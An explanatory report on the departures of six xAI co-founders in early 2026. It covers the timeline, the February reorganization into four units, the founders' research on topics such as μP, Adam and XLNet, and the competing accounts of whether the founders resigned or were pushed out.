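# The departure of six xAI co-founders, January to March 2026

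## xAI, its founders and the order in which six of them left

xAI was an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded in March 2023 together with eleven engineers and researchers. Its main product was Grok, a family of language models and the chatbot that runs on them. Three of the eleven left in 2024 and 2025. Six more left between January and mid-March 2026: Greg Yang, Tony Wu, Jimmy Ba, Toby Pohlen, Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang. In the middle of that run SpaceX bought the company. SpaceX has since renamed it twice, most recently in October 2026 to SpaceX Super Intelligence, but it was still xAI when the six left.

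### The founding team

Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023. Musk announced it on 12 July with a website and a mission to "understand the true nature of the universe". Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, counted twelve men on the site, including Musk. That list defines the co-founders of xAI more than their job titles do, because the titles varied. When Fortune (2023) reviewed the team that November, Manuel Kroiss and Kyle Kosic called themselves co-founders on LinkedIn, while Pohlen called himself a founding member and Ross Nordeen only a "member of the technical staff".

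IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk launches new AI company xAI* gives the full names of the eleven founders other than Musk. Six had worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind: Igor Babuschkin, Kroiss, Wu (full first name Yuhuai), Christian Szegedy, Pohlen and Dai. Babuschkin had also spent nearly two years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where Kosic had also worked. Yang came from Microsoft. Nordeen, who had been a technical program manager at Tesla, was the only one of the eleven with a background at Musk's own companies.

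Ba and Zhang came from the University of Toronto, where Ba was an assistant professor on leave. He was probably the best-known researcher of the eleven. In 2014 he and Diederik Kingma published the paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a neural network's internal numbers as it trains. By the time xAI launched, the paper had 95,460 citations, the most of any AI paper according to Metz and McBride.

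Three of the eleven co-founders had left by the start of 2026. Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, moved to OpenAI in mid-2024. Szegedy left in February 2025, and Babuschkin left that August to start a venture capital firm, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026).

### What xAI made and sold

Making a model like Grok begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. Software repeatedly gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of what comes next with the real continuation, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Later, reasoning training teaches the model to work through problems in steps, mostly through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a math problem, for example, and the training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

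A coding tool uses such a model to write, edit and run software at a user's request. By early 2026 the established ones included Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and Nolan named both as rivals to xAI's coding and agents project. xAI came late to this market. On 9 January 2026 the Chinese technology site DoNews reported in *xAI*, its running list of headlines about the company, that xAI would release its first coding tool, Grok Build, in February.

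By then, xAI sold subscriptions to Grok and charged other companies to use its models in their software. It also offered Grok Imagine, which generated images and video. Since March 2025, when it merged with Musk's social network X (formerly Twitter), it had also sold advertising and paid accounts on X.

The investor Tunguz, summarizing the filing SpaceX made before its stock market listing, puts the AI segment's 2025 revenue at $3.2 billion and its operating loss at about two dollars for every dollar of revenue. The segment combines X's advertising and subscriptions with xAI's computing infrastructure, so the figures don't show how much Grok earned.

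At a staff meeting in February 2026, executives told employees that Imagine was generating 50 million videos a day and had produced more than 6 billion images in 30 days. TechCrunch's *xAI lays out interplanetary ambitions in public all-hands* pointed out that users had been flooding X with sexualized deepfakes during that period, and that the totals probably include many of them.

### The dates

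Five of the six announced their own exits, so their dates are firm to within a day. Dai's rests on press reports.

| Date (2026) | Event | Where the date comes from | Remaining of the eleven | Remaining with Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | (starting point) | | 8 | 9 |
| 20 January | Greg Yang leaves | His own post on X | 7 | 8 |
| 2 February | SpaceX announces its purchase of xAI | Statement on SpaceX's website | 7 | 8 |
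| 9 or 10 February | Tony Wu leaves | His own post on X; reports differ on the day | 6 | 7 |
| 10 February | Jimmy Ba leaves | His own post on X | 5 | 6 |
| 10 February | Musk presents the reorganization to staff | Reports of the meeting; Musk's post about it came on the 11th | 5 | 6 |
| 26 February | Toby Pohlen leaves | His own post on X | 4 | 5 |
| 2 to 12 March | Zihang Dai leaves | Press reports only | 3 | 4 |
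| 12 March | Guodong Zhang leaves | His own announcement | 2 | 3 |

The January date is easy to establish because Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026) covered Yang's post on the Tuesday it appeared. The date of the merger, SpaceX's all-stock purchase of xAI, is also easy to establish because Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) took it from a statement Musk had signed.

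Sources differ by a day on when Wu left. Nolan says he left on Monday, 9 February. Wayt, in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover*, says the announcement came "early Tuesday", and The Decoder (2026) also dated the news 10 February. A post from around midnight would explain the difference, since late Monday evening in California, where xAI had its headquarters, is already Tuesday in New York. Ba's post followed within about a day, and both Nolan and Wayt date it to Tuesday.

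The reorganization is harder to date, and its place in the order of events matters for working out what caused what. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) put the staff meeting on Wednesday, 11 February. Conger and Mac (2026), reporters for The New York Times, which heard the meeting, put it on Tuesday evening. TechCrunch also reports Tuesday evening and adds that xAI published the video on Wednesday. The meeting therefore probably took place on Tuesday.

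But Musk also wrote on the Wednesday that xAI "was reorganized a few days ago", in a post reproduced by Dataconomy. Taken literally, that puts the new structure before both Wu's and Ba's announcements, whereas Bloomberg described the restructuring as coming after both exits. The two accounts could both be true if Musk had settled the plan over the preceding days and only presented it to the whole staff on Tuesday, but not if the two founders quit first and he then reorganized xAI around their absence.

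Pohlen's last day was probably 26 February, although DoNews gives the 27th. *Elon Musk's xAI Loses Half Its Founders As Toby Pohlen Steps Down* (Sen, 2026), published at 2:05 a.m. on the 27th, reports that he posted about his departure late on Thursday the 26th. In that post, quoted by Business Today (2026), he wrote, "Today was my last day".

Reports of when Dai left differ by a week. On Friday, 13 March, Business Today (2026) reported that he had left "last week", meaning 2 to 8 March, and noted that his X profile no longer had an xAI badge. *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published the following Monday and relying on Business Insider, reported that two co-founders had left "last week", meaning 9 to 15 March. The order is clearer than the date, since Business Today reported that Dai had already left while Zhang, according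 to The Information, was still planning to leave.

Zhang announced his exit on Thursday, 12 March. Musk posted the same day that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it, as Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported.

### The four units of the February reorganization

At the February meeting Musk divided xAI into four units. The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs* names a head for each:

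- Grok, meaning the chatbot and its voice product, went to Aman Madaan, who was not one of the founders.
- Coding went to Manuel Kroiss, along with machine learning infrastructure, the systems on which the company trains and runs its models.
- Grok Imagine went to Guodong Zhang.
- Macrohard went to Toby Pohlen.

Macrohard, whose name is a joke about Microsoft, aimed to build AI agents that could do the work of an office worker or a whole software company. Agents are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) quotes a recording of a meeting in which Musk told staff that the project was meant to achieve "full digital emulation of entire companies". Pohlen told colleagues at the same meeting that AI should be able to design complete rocket engines.

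According to the investment platform Longport, all four heads reported directly to Musk. He had organized the units by product, and none was named after a research stage such as pretraining or reasoning. According to Field, the main Grok model was in the same unit as the voice product, so pretraining and reasoning work presumably went there. Wu had led the reasoning team and Ba had led research and safety, but neither area had its own unit in the new structure.

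Five of the eleven were still at the company after Ba left. Pohlen, Zhang and Kroiss each got a unit to run, but Dai and Nordeen did not. Pohlen left 16 days after the meeting and Zhang 30 days after it, so by mid-March Kroiss was the only founder still running a unit.

### Why the counts differ

Most press counts of the departures are consistent with each other, but they can seem contradictory because reporters have used two totals for the founding team. The 2023 list includes Musk, so the team has twelve members with him and eleven without him.

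Take mid-March 2026. Three founders had left before the year began and six had left since, which makes nine. Subtract nine from eleven and two remain, Kroiss and Nordeen. Subtract nine from twelve and three remain, because Musk is now in the count. Quiroz-Gutierrez's "nine of the original 11" and a statement that three of twelve were left would describe the same company on the same day. (Three was also the correct number without Musk for a short time, after Dai had gone and before Zhang had.)

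The February reports that half the founders had left also depend on counting Musk as a founder. Six people had left after Ba's exit, and Nolan, Field and The Decoder all counted them out of twelve, which gives exactly half. Without Musk the total is eleven, and the share rises to 55 percent. Eleven is the better base for measuring how much of the recruited team xAI lost, because Musk was never going to resign from his own company as the others did, and including him makes every share of departures look slightly smaller.

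"Six" can also refer to two different groups of co-founders. The six whom Nolan counted on 11 February were Kosic, Szegedy, Babuschkin, Yang, Wu and Ba. The six who left between January and mid-March 2026 were Yang, Wu, Ba, Pohlen, Dai and Zhang. Only Yang, Wu and Ba are in both groups.

Some figures are simple mistakes. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that two co-founders had left in February, but Wu, Ba and Pohlen all left that month. The same article's total of nine is correct. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* says Musk launched the company "with 12 co-founders" and that ten had gone. The only way to reach ten for mid-March is to subtract the remaining two, a count that excludes Musk, from a twelve that includes him.

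The figure of ten departures became correct for a few days in late March, after Kroiss left and before Nordeen did. By 28 March, when The Next Web published *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026), all eleven had left, or eleven of twelve counting Musk.

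## What the six had worked on

Before xAI existed, most of the six were already known for research on how to build and train neural networks. Their jobs at xAI are harder to trace than that research, which they published. Musk took a closer interest in the company during 2025, and Wayt, in *The People Running Elon Musk's xAI*, described "frequent reorganizations, demotions and firings" on the teams that built its models and products. A job title from the autumn could therefore easily have been out of date by February.

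### Greg Yang

Yang spent five years at Microsoft's research division, according to Fortune, and worked on the mathematics of very wide neural networks. A network is a stack of layers, and its width is the number of simple units in each layer, in practice a few hundred or a few thousand. Some of the equations get simpler if the width grows without limit, just as the average of a million dice rolls is easier to predict than the average of ten. Yang developed this idea in a series of papers called Tensor Programs.

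*Tensor Programs V* (2022) turned the theory into something engineers could use. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) lists ten authors for it in its references, including Yang, Edward Hu and Igor Babuschkin. Babuschkin later co-founded xAI with Yang. *Tensor Programs V* addresses the cost of choosing hyperparameters, the settings that people fix before training starts. The best known is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network's parameters, its internal numbers. If it is too low, the model learns slowly. If it is too high, training can diverge, meaning that the parameters get out of control and the run fails. Engineers usually find a good learning rate by training the model many times with different ones, which they can't afford to do when a single run already strains the budget.

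With the standard way of setting up a network, researchers can't take the shortcut of tuning a small copy of a model and using the same settings on the large one. Yang and his co-authors trained simple image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 units, and the best learning rate shifted roughly tenfold over that range. The rate that worked well for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest.

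A toy network from the paper helps explain why. It multiplies an input x by each number in a random list U, multiplies each result by the matching number in a second list, V, and adds everything up. At width n, each list has n numbers and the output is V₁U₁x + V₂U₂x + … + VₙUₙx. At the start, positive and negative terms largely cancel. But one training step adds a multiple of U to V, so the output gains a multiple of U₁² + U₂² + … + Uₙ². Squares are never negative, so these terms don't cancel, and their sum grows in proportion to n. With the same learning rate, the step changes the output about 32 times as much at width 8,192 as at width 256.

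Yang's solution, the maximal update parametrization or μP, gives each kind of layer its own rule for how its starting values and learning rate depend on width. Lowering the learning rate everywhere as the network gets wider wouldn't work, because some parts of a language model, such as the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words), change at a pace that doesn't depend on width, so they would almost stop learning. In the toy network, μP gives V smaller starting values and divides its learning rate by n, which cancels the growth. It also multiplies U's learning rate by n, because U would otherwise change too slowly. The best settings then barely change as the network widens, so an engineer can copy them from a small model to a large one.

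The paper's largest test used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters:

- The researchers built a small model by cutting the width from 4,096 to 256. It had about 40 million parameters, 168 times fewer.
- They trained it 467 times with randomly chosen settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and 117 times on 16 billion. In total, 366 of the runs finished without diverging.
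- From the results they chose a learning rate of 0.006, multiplied the usual starting values by 2.5 and the word embeddings by 10, and left the other settings alone.
- They then trained the full model on 300 billion tokens with those settings.

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. That product is 40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion), or about 1.31 × 10²⁰, for the search and 6.7 billion × 300 billion, or about 2.01 × 10²¹, for the full model. The search used about 6.5 percent as much compute as the training run, which the paper rounds to 7 percent. Running the same 467 trials on the full-size model would have used as much compute as about eleven training runs.

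The tuned model ended with a prediction error of 1.98 on text outside its training data, compared with 2.03 for a 6.7-billion-parameter model that the team retrained with GPT-3's original settings. On most tasks, the tuned model was about as good as a GPT-3 model twice its size.

Either of two other differences between the models could explain some of the improvement. The retrained model mistakenly used an older method of representing word positions. The team also switched the tuned model, but not the retrained one, to more precise arithmetic, which stopped it from diverging.

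A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation is more convincing because both approaches had the same computing budget and the team repeated each search 25 times. Tuning a quarter-width copy led to a median translation score of 35.33, against 35.00 for tuning the full model directly. The gap was much larger at the 25th percentile, where the scores were 35.27 and 33.62. Copying the small model's settings to the full model without μP made training diverge. The method's main benefit in this test was reliability, since trials on a small model take less computing, so the same budget covers many more of them and an unlucky sample of settings does less harm.

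Settings meant mainly to stop a model from memorizing its training data, such as dropout, don't transfer well. The mathematics covers transfer to wider networks, but the evidence for transfer to deeper ones was only experimental. In 2024, Yang and three co-authors published Part VI of the series, on very deep networks.

In November 2023 Yang's title at xAI was "mathematician". Business Insider's *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk* describes the jobs of several founders but not his. His research is most useful for pretraining, where a company may get only one attempt at a very expensive run. It is unclear how much of his research went into Grok.

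### Jimmy Ba

Ba's most famous work concerns the training step. For each parameter, the software calculates a gradient, which measures how quickly the model's error rises as that parameter increases. The simplest method, stochastic gradient descent, subtracts from each parameter its gradient times a small number called the learning rate. But each gradient is noisy because it comes from a small sample of the data, and gradients can differ so much in size that no single learning rate suits all the parameters.

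The method that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed deals with both. (A coin flip decided whose name went first.) For a parameter θ with gradient g, each step works as follows:

1. Update an average of recent gradients: m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g.
2. Update an average of their squares: v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².
3. Correct both for having started at zero: m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ), where t counts the steps so far.
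4. Move the parameter: θ ← θ − α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

The suggested defaults are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The ε term prevents division by zero.

Adam moves each parameter according to how consistent its recent gradients have been, mostly regardless of their size. If the gradient is 2 at every step, m̂ and √v̂ are both 2, and the parameter moves by 0.001. If the gradient is 200 at every step, the parameter still moves by 0.001. But if the gradient keeps switching between 2 and −2, the average m̂ shrinks to about 0.1 while √v̂ stays at 2, so the steps become about twenty times smaller. Kingma and Ba compare the ratio m̂/√v̂ to a signal-to-noise ratio. It tends to fall as training approaches a good solution, so the steps shrink by themselves.

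The correction in step 3 matters early on. After one gradient, m is 0.1g and √v is about 0.03 times the size of g, so without the correction the first move would be more than three times as large as intended.

Kingma and Ba's experiments suggest that Adam combined the strengths of existing methods. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a simple classifier improved about as fast with Adam as with gradient descent with momentum, and faster than with AdaGrad, an earlier adaptive method. On movie reviews, where each review uses only a small part of the vocabulary and useful gradients are rare, AdaGrad easily beat gradient descent with momentum, and Adam kept up with AdaGrad. Kingma and Ba's mathematical guarantee covers only convex problems, which have no false low points for training to get stuck in. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the case for using Adam there was experimental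 from the start.

Adam has held up well. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) counts it among the standard tools and credits its default settings with strong results across many kinds of problem. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025), however, recommends gradient descent, optionally with momentum, as the baseline for the best possible test performance, and suggests the variant AdamW to those who stay with Adam.

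Adam is also the reason for one of the rules in Yang's method, μP. Adam's steps don't shrink with the gradient, so thousands of them in a wide layer can push the output in the same direction and add up to a very large change. μP therefore divides Adam's learning rate for the hidden layers by their width.

Ba led research and safety at xAI, according to Nolan. Particle's *Two xAI Co-Founders Leave Within 48 Hours* summarizes a Business Insider report, based on internal charts and unnamed people, that recent reorganizations had moved some of his and Wu's duties under Zhang before Ba left.

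Ba's share probably went to Wu and Zhang in late 2025. In its org chart of xAI, last updated on 23 November 2025, The Information described the two as among the most important figures at the company and noted that Musk had promoted both that year. Wu's role must then have shrunk within about ten weeks, because Business Insider also reports that xAI had narrowed it by the time he left. This order of events is inferred from the dates of the two accounts. If it is right, Zhang gained the most from both changes.

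### Tony Wu

Wu had been at Stanford as well as Google. He researched how to get computers to do mathematics, and in particular autoformalization, which means automatically translating ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language. Mathematicians write in a mix of ordinary language and symbols, and a computer can't reliably check an argument in that form. It can check one in a formal language, because the notation is strict enough to determine whether each step follows from the rules.

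People had tried for decades to automate the translation of mathematics into formal language, mostly with hand-written rules. Wu and colleagues took a much simpler approach in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022). They gave a general language model a few examples of correct translations and asked it to translate a new statement. The paper stresses that this worked even with models not trained for the task.

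*Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) gives a success rate of 25.3 percent for this kind of prompting on high-school-level problems. The model was Codex, an early OpenAI system that shares its name with the company's later coding tool.

Only one translation in four was correct, but formal mathematics was scarce, and Wu and colleagues found that the translated statements helped to train programs that search for proofs. They hoped that better translation would provide more training material for these programs, and that better programs would in turn improve the translation. They thought this loop could eventually reach human level at both tasks.

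A proof checker still can't detect a mistranslated statement, because it tests only the proof. If a model turned "the square of every even number is even" into "the square of every even number is a number," the checker would accept a proof of the second statement, which is trivially true. Only a person or another program comparing the two statements would find the mistake.

Wu and colleagues also pointed out that, to use a large mathematical theory without retraining, a model would need all the theory's definitions in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The context windows of 2022 models were too small for this.

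By 2025 the field had moved beyond Wu's prompting method, which *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025) lists among earlier work. The paper's approach first teaches a model the formal language and then trains it to reason about the translation. The subject is closely related to the reasoning training that Wu later led at xAI, which also needs many problems whose answers a computer can check.

Reports from the week he left describe his job differently. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) says he reported directly to Musk and was responsible for reasoning and for foundation models, the general models underneath products like the chatbot. Wayt mentions only the reasoning teams. The wider description may fit his job at its height in 2025, before xAI narrowed it.

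### Toby Pohlen

Pohlen was more of an engineer by background. He spent over six years at DeepMind and was a staff research engineer there when he left.

At xAI he led the computer use team, according to Business Insider. Computer use is an AI model's ability to operate ordinary software as a person does. The model receives an image of the screen, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, receives a new image and continues until the task is done. This lets it work with programs that have no interface for other software to use, including much of the software in a typical office.

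In February 2026 Musk put him in charge of Macrohard, which depended on that ability, so the appointment was less of a change than the new title suggests. Business Insider doesn't date his time with the computer use team, and the two jobs may have overlapped or even been the same one. He may therefore have spent longer on the work than the 16 days he headed the new unit.

### Zihang Dai

Dai's best-known papers are about how much text a language model can use at once and in what order it should learn to predict that text.

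The transformer, the design behind modern language models, relates every token in a passage to the others, so doubling the passage's length roughly quadruples the computation. *Relational Memory Augmented Language Models* (2022) explains that the usual compromise was to cut long documents into fixed-length segments and process each one separately. The model then has no access to anything before the cut. If one segment ends with a character's name and the next begins with "she", the model can't use the name to work out who "she" is.

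Transformer-XL, which Dai and colleagues published in 2019, stores the internal results for one segment of text and reuses them when processing the next. Training treats the stored results as fixed and doesn't work backward through them, which limits the computation needed. The model's reach grows with the number of layers, because each layer uses results from the layer below it in the previous segment, and those results already drew on the segment before. A model with twelve layers can therefore pick up some information from about twelve segments back.

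*Mind The Facts* (2020) states that Transformer-XL can learn connections 450 percent longer than a standard transformer can, and that it runs up to 1,800 times faster once trained. It is faster because it can reuse stored results, whereas a standard transformer with a sliding window has to process the whole window again for each new token.

Dai's other well-known paper, *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019), came out the same year and aimed to improve on BERT, the leading pretraining method of the time. (This is Zhilin Yang, not Greg. He and Dai shared the main credit for both papers.) BERT hides about 15 percent of the tokens in a passage and learns to fill the gaps. Unlike a model that reads from left to right, it can use the words on both sides of a gap.

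BERT guesses each hidden word separately. If both words of the city's name are hidden in "She flew to Buenos Aires on Monday", "Los" is a sensible guess for the first, because of Los Angeles, and "Aires" for the second, but BERT has no way to make the two guesses agree. Its training also marks hidden words with a special symbol that never appears in the text people later use the model on.

XLNet avoids both problems by predicting words in many different orders. For any order z, the probability of the whole passage is a product:

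p(x) = p(x_z1) · p(x_z2 | x_z1) · p(x_z3 | x_z1, x_z2) · …

Each factor is the probability of one word given the words that came earlier in that order. A passage of T words has T! possible orders, or 120 for five words, and training samples from them. The words stay in place in the sentence, and only the order of prediction changes. The model sometimes predicts "Aires" after "Buenos" and sometimes before it, but the second prediction always takes the first word into account. Over many passages, the model learns to predict the word at each position using context from both sides.

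To predict the fourth word, the model must use that word's position but not the word itself. When it later predicts the second word, it needs both the fourth word and its position. XLNet therefore keeps two versions of every position, one with the word and one without. Training was also slow at first, so the researchers had the model predict only the last words in each order, for which it has the most context.

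Under comparable conditions, XLNet beat BERT on 20 tasks, often by a wide margin. But its order of prediction didn't become the norm for chatbots, and Grok, like its main rivals, is pretrained to predict text from left to right. Transformer-XL's focus on long inputs has stayed more relevant. It was meant to connect pieces of text that are far apart, and a coding tool may have to connect a line in one file with a definition thousands of lines away.

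Dai also ended up in coding, working on Grok Code, according to Business Insider. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting, calls him one of the most senior members of xAI's technical staff. He probably spent his last weeks in the coding unit under Kroiss.

### Guodong Zhang and the question of who led pretraining

Zhang researched how to train neural networks at the University of Toronto. Metz and McBride noted that he and Ba both listed an internship at DeepMind. In November 2023 he was a member of xAI's technical staff and founding team, with no title that set him apart. Two years later he was among the most important people in the company, and by February 2026 he had taken over work from Ba and Wu.

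According to Business Insider, Zhang led both Grok Code and Grok Imagine. The February reorganization formally gave coding to Kroiss and left Zhang with Imagine, so Zhang either ran Grok Code before then or kept some responsibility for it afterward. His role in Grok Code matters because, according to the Financial Times, Musk later blamed him for problems with the coding product.

It is less clear who was in charge of pretraining. Press reports connect three of the co-founders with it.

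| Co-founder | Role as reported | Date of report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Wu | Responsible for foundation models and reasoning | 10 February 2026 | The Decoder |
| Guodong Zhang | Head of pretraining for Grok models | Mid-March 2026 | Il Sole 24 Ore, from the Financial Times |
| Manuel Kroiss | Led the pretraining team | 28 March 2026 | The Next Web |

Zhang's title is the most puzzling of these. The Reuters report *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters*, carried by Newswav, draws on the same Financial Times reporting but calls him head of the Imagine team. Bloomberg's own report also says he oversaw image generation. Il Sole 24 Ore's English text is a machine translation of an Italian summary and may contain errors, but a translation error seems unlikely to have turned an image generator into pretraining. The Financial Times probably did connect Zhang with pretraining,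 and Reuters may have preferred the title he had held since February.

The Next Web's claim about Kroiss could be consistent with this. It dates from more than two weeks after Zhang left, so Kroiss may have taken over by then. He would have been the natural choice, since he already ran the systems xAI trained its models on. Or he may have led the team all along, under Zhang.

Wu is the least likely to have led pretraining. "Foundation models" can include pretraining, but the other accounts of his job tie him to reasoning. Most likely, Zhang had overall charge of pretraining for some time between his promotion in 2025 and his exit on 12 March, and Kroiss led the team by the time he left himself. The evidence for Kroiss is a little firmer, because The Next Web describes his role directly, while Zhang's title has passed through a summary and a translation.

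## Who left and who was pushed out

Musk and the departing founders gave the public different accounts of the exits. Musk said xAI had outgrown its structure and some of its people, and later said he had to rebuild the whole company. The founders thanked their colleagues and talked about the future, but only Yang gave a definite reason for leaving.

### Musk's account

At the February staff meeting, Musk told employees that xAI had grown large enough to need a different organization. He said some people were better suited to a young company than to a larger, later one, according to Reuters' *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026). The next day he wrote on X that the structure of a fast-growing company "must evolve just like any living organism", and that this had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". He wished them well, according to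 Tangermann's *Cofounders Fleeing Elon Musk’s xAI*.

This is a reasonable view of how companies grow. In 2023 xAI was twelve people, most of them researchers. By February 2026 it had more than 1,000 employees, according to AIChief's *Musk Says xAI Exits Were 'Push,' Not Poaching*, a rewrite of a TechCrunch article. Someone who can invent a training method may be bad at running a large department with a product to release. The four product units also left no separate place for Wu's reasoning work or Ba's research and safety work, so on this account both men could have lost their positions without failing at anything.

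On 12 March, the day Zhang left, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He added, "Same thing happened with Tesla." Tangermann quoted the post in *Elon Musk Says He’s Epically Screwed Up at xAI*. Musk has been Tesla's chief executive since 2008, and Tesla later became the world's most valuable carmaker. If xAI were on the same path, losing its early team could be part of becoming a much better company.

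The March statement deserves some trust because it went against Musk's interests. Tesla had disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI on 28 January, and SpaceX bought the company days later. Electrek's *Musk admits xAI ‘not built right’* (2026) pointed out that Musk was now calling something broken that he had just sold to his own investors. Tesla shareholders were already suing him over the investment, and in The Next Web's view the admission had helped their case. People rarely say something that awkward unless they believe it, so Musk was probably unhappy with how xAI worked. But he didn't write that he had removed anyone. The Next Web even took the post as support for the founders who had left, reasoning that researchers have little cause to stay for a rebuild once their boss has called the first attempt a failure.

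When Musk wrote in February about parting ways with people, he can have meant at most two of the six co-founders, Wu and Ba, because Yang had left three weeks earlier and Pohlen, Dai and Zhang still worked at xAI. He may have meant neither, since xAI also laid off staff in the reorganization. Nolan counted at least six researchers who left around the same time, besides the two founders, and AIChief counted at least eleven engineers. Some of them can't have lost their jobs because of the reorganization. Vahid Kazemi, a machine learning researcher, told NBC that he had quit just before SpaceX acquired xAI, according to Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* (2026).

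Journalists disagreed about whether Musk had said the founders were forced out. AIChief thought he had said so outright, but eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* noted that he hadn't specified, and Tangermann thought it unclear whether the founders had left voluntarily. eWeek's reading is the most accurate. "Required" suggests that the company made the decision, but people say "parting ways" about both resignations and dismissals, and Musk named nobody.

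Musk's explanation also fits badly with what happened next. If he was choosing people who suited a larger company, he must have thought Pohlen and Zhang did, because he put each of them in charge of one of the four units. Both left within 30 days. Either he misjudged them or suitability for the later stages didn't decide who stayed. The worst problems may have come to light only after the reorganization, when managers from SpaceX and Tesla audited xAI, but that is a new explanation for the March exits and doesn't support the one he gave in February.

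### The founders' account

Five of the six posted about leaving, and the posts have a lot in common.

- Yang wrote that he had Lyme disease and would concentrate on getting better.
- Wu wrote "I resigned from xAI today" and that it was "time for my next chapter". He would miss "the people, the warrooms, and all those battles", according to the Memphis Flyer.
- Ba began with "Last day at xAI", thanked Musk for bringing the founders together and promised to stay close "as a friend of the team". Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI* quotes the post at length.
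- Pohlen summed up his time as "Three years, thousands of PRs, and a million jokes". (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program's code.)
- Zhang, like Ba, began with "Last day at xAI". He called the three years a "wild journey" and said he was excited about his next chapter.

The best argument for taking these posts at face value is that few people in any industry were freer to leave. The Next Web makes this argument most directly. It says the founders "did not need to be there" because rival laboratories would have paid a great deal for them, and it concludes that all eleven chose to go.

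Wu's post also hints at a positive reason for leaving. "A small team armed with AIs can move mountains," he wrote. If a few people with good tools can now do the work of a large company, such a company is less attractive to an ambitious researcher. A day later, Ba similarly predicted an age of "100x productivity with the right tools". Some of the engineers who left that week acted on the idea. At least three were starting something together, according to TechCrunch, as quoted by Newser.

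Still, good prospects elsewhere don't show that someone resigned freely. A researcher with several offers can leave a job he likes for a better one, but he will probably also quit sooner than someone with no offers if his boss cuts his job in half. The Next Web's argument explains why the founders could leave but does little to explain why they did. It also doesn't address the report, published two weeks earlier, that Musk had taken away Zhang's main duties.

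### How much the public statements prove

A friendly farewell post is weak evidence that a founder chose to leave, because people write one whether or not they wanted to go. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a founder is equally likely to have chosen to leave or to have been pushed out. Suppose 95 percent of those who choose to leave write a friendly post, and 90 percent of those who are pushed out do the same. A friendly post then lowers the probability that the founder was pushed out from 50 percent to about 49 percent. Other rates would give a similar result as long as they were close together.

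The founders' cheerful farewell posts are probably close to useless as evidence of whether they left by choice. Friends still at the company, future employers and investors read these posts, and severance agreements often forbid criticism. The founders were also writing on a social network that Musk owned, about a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zhang's post is the clearest example, because it is as cheerful as the others even though the evidence that he was pushed out is the strongest.

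The specific details in the co-founders' statements are better evidence of why they left than the tone is. Yang named an illness. Wu used the word "resigned", whereas "last day" means only that the job has ended. Even someone who did resign may have been pressured to.

Musk had two reasons to present resignations as removals. xAI's new owner was about to go public, and investors would worry more about founders walking out than about a chief executive replacing them. TechCrunch wrote at the time, in a passage Newser quotes, that Musk's comments seemed "designed to control the narrative". He also wrote in the post about parting ways that xAI was "hiring aggressively", and candidates would rather join a company that has outgrown some of its staff than one that its staff are fleeing. These motives don't make his statement false, because he would have had the same reasons to publish it if it were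 true, but they do mean that his general remarks can't establish whether any particular founder resigned or was removed.

The most useful evidence is what happened to each founder's job, because colleagues can often see who has lost a team but can only guess at motives. A founder can reasonably be described as "pushed out" if Musk dismissed him, or if he resigned after Musk had taken away his main duties. A founder who resigned with his main duties intact chose to go, even if he was tired or fed up.

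Most of what is known about the founders' duties comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, Business Insider or The Information. Other outlets mostly repeated those three. For example, the claim that Musk forced founders out in March appears in several articles, but these usually repeat one Financial Times report and don't independently confirm it.

### Greg Yang

Yang's exit is the easiest to judge. He announced on 20 January that he was stepping down after being diagnosed with Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that can cause long-lasting fatigue and pain. He would remain an informal adviser while he recovered. Bloomberg reported that day that he believed he had caught the disease long before, and that the symptoms became noticeable only after he "pushed [himself] hard building xAI" and weakened his immune system.

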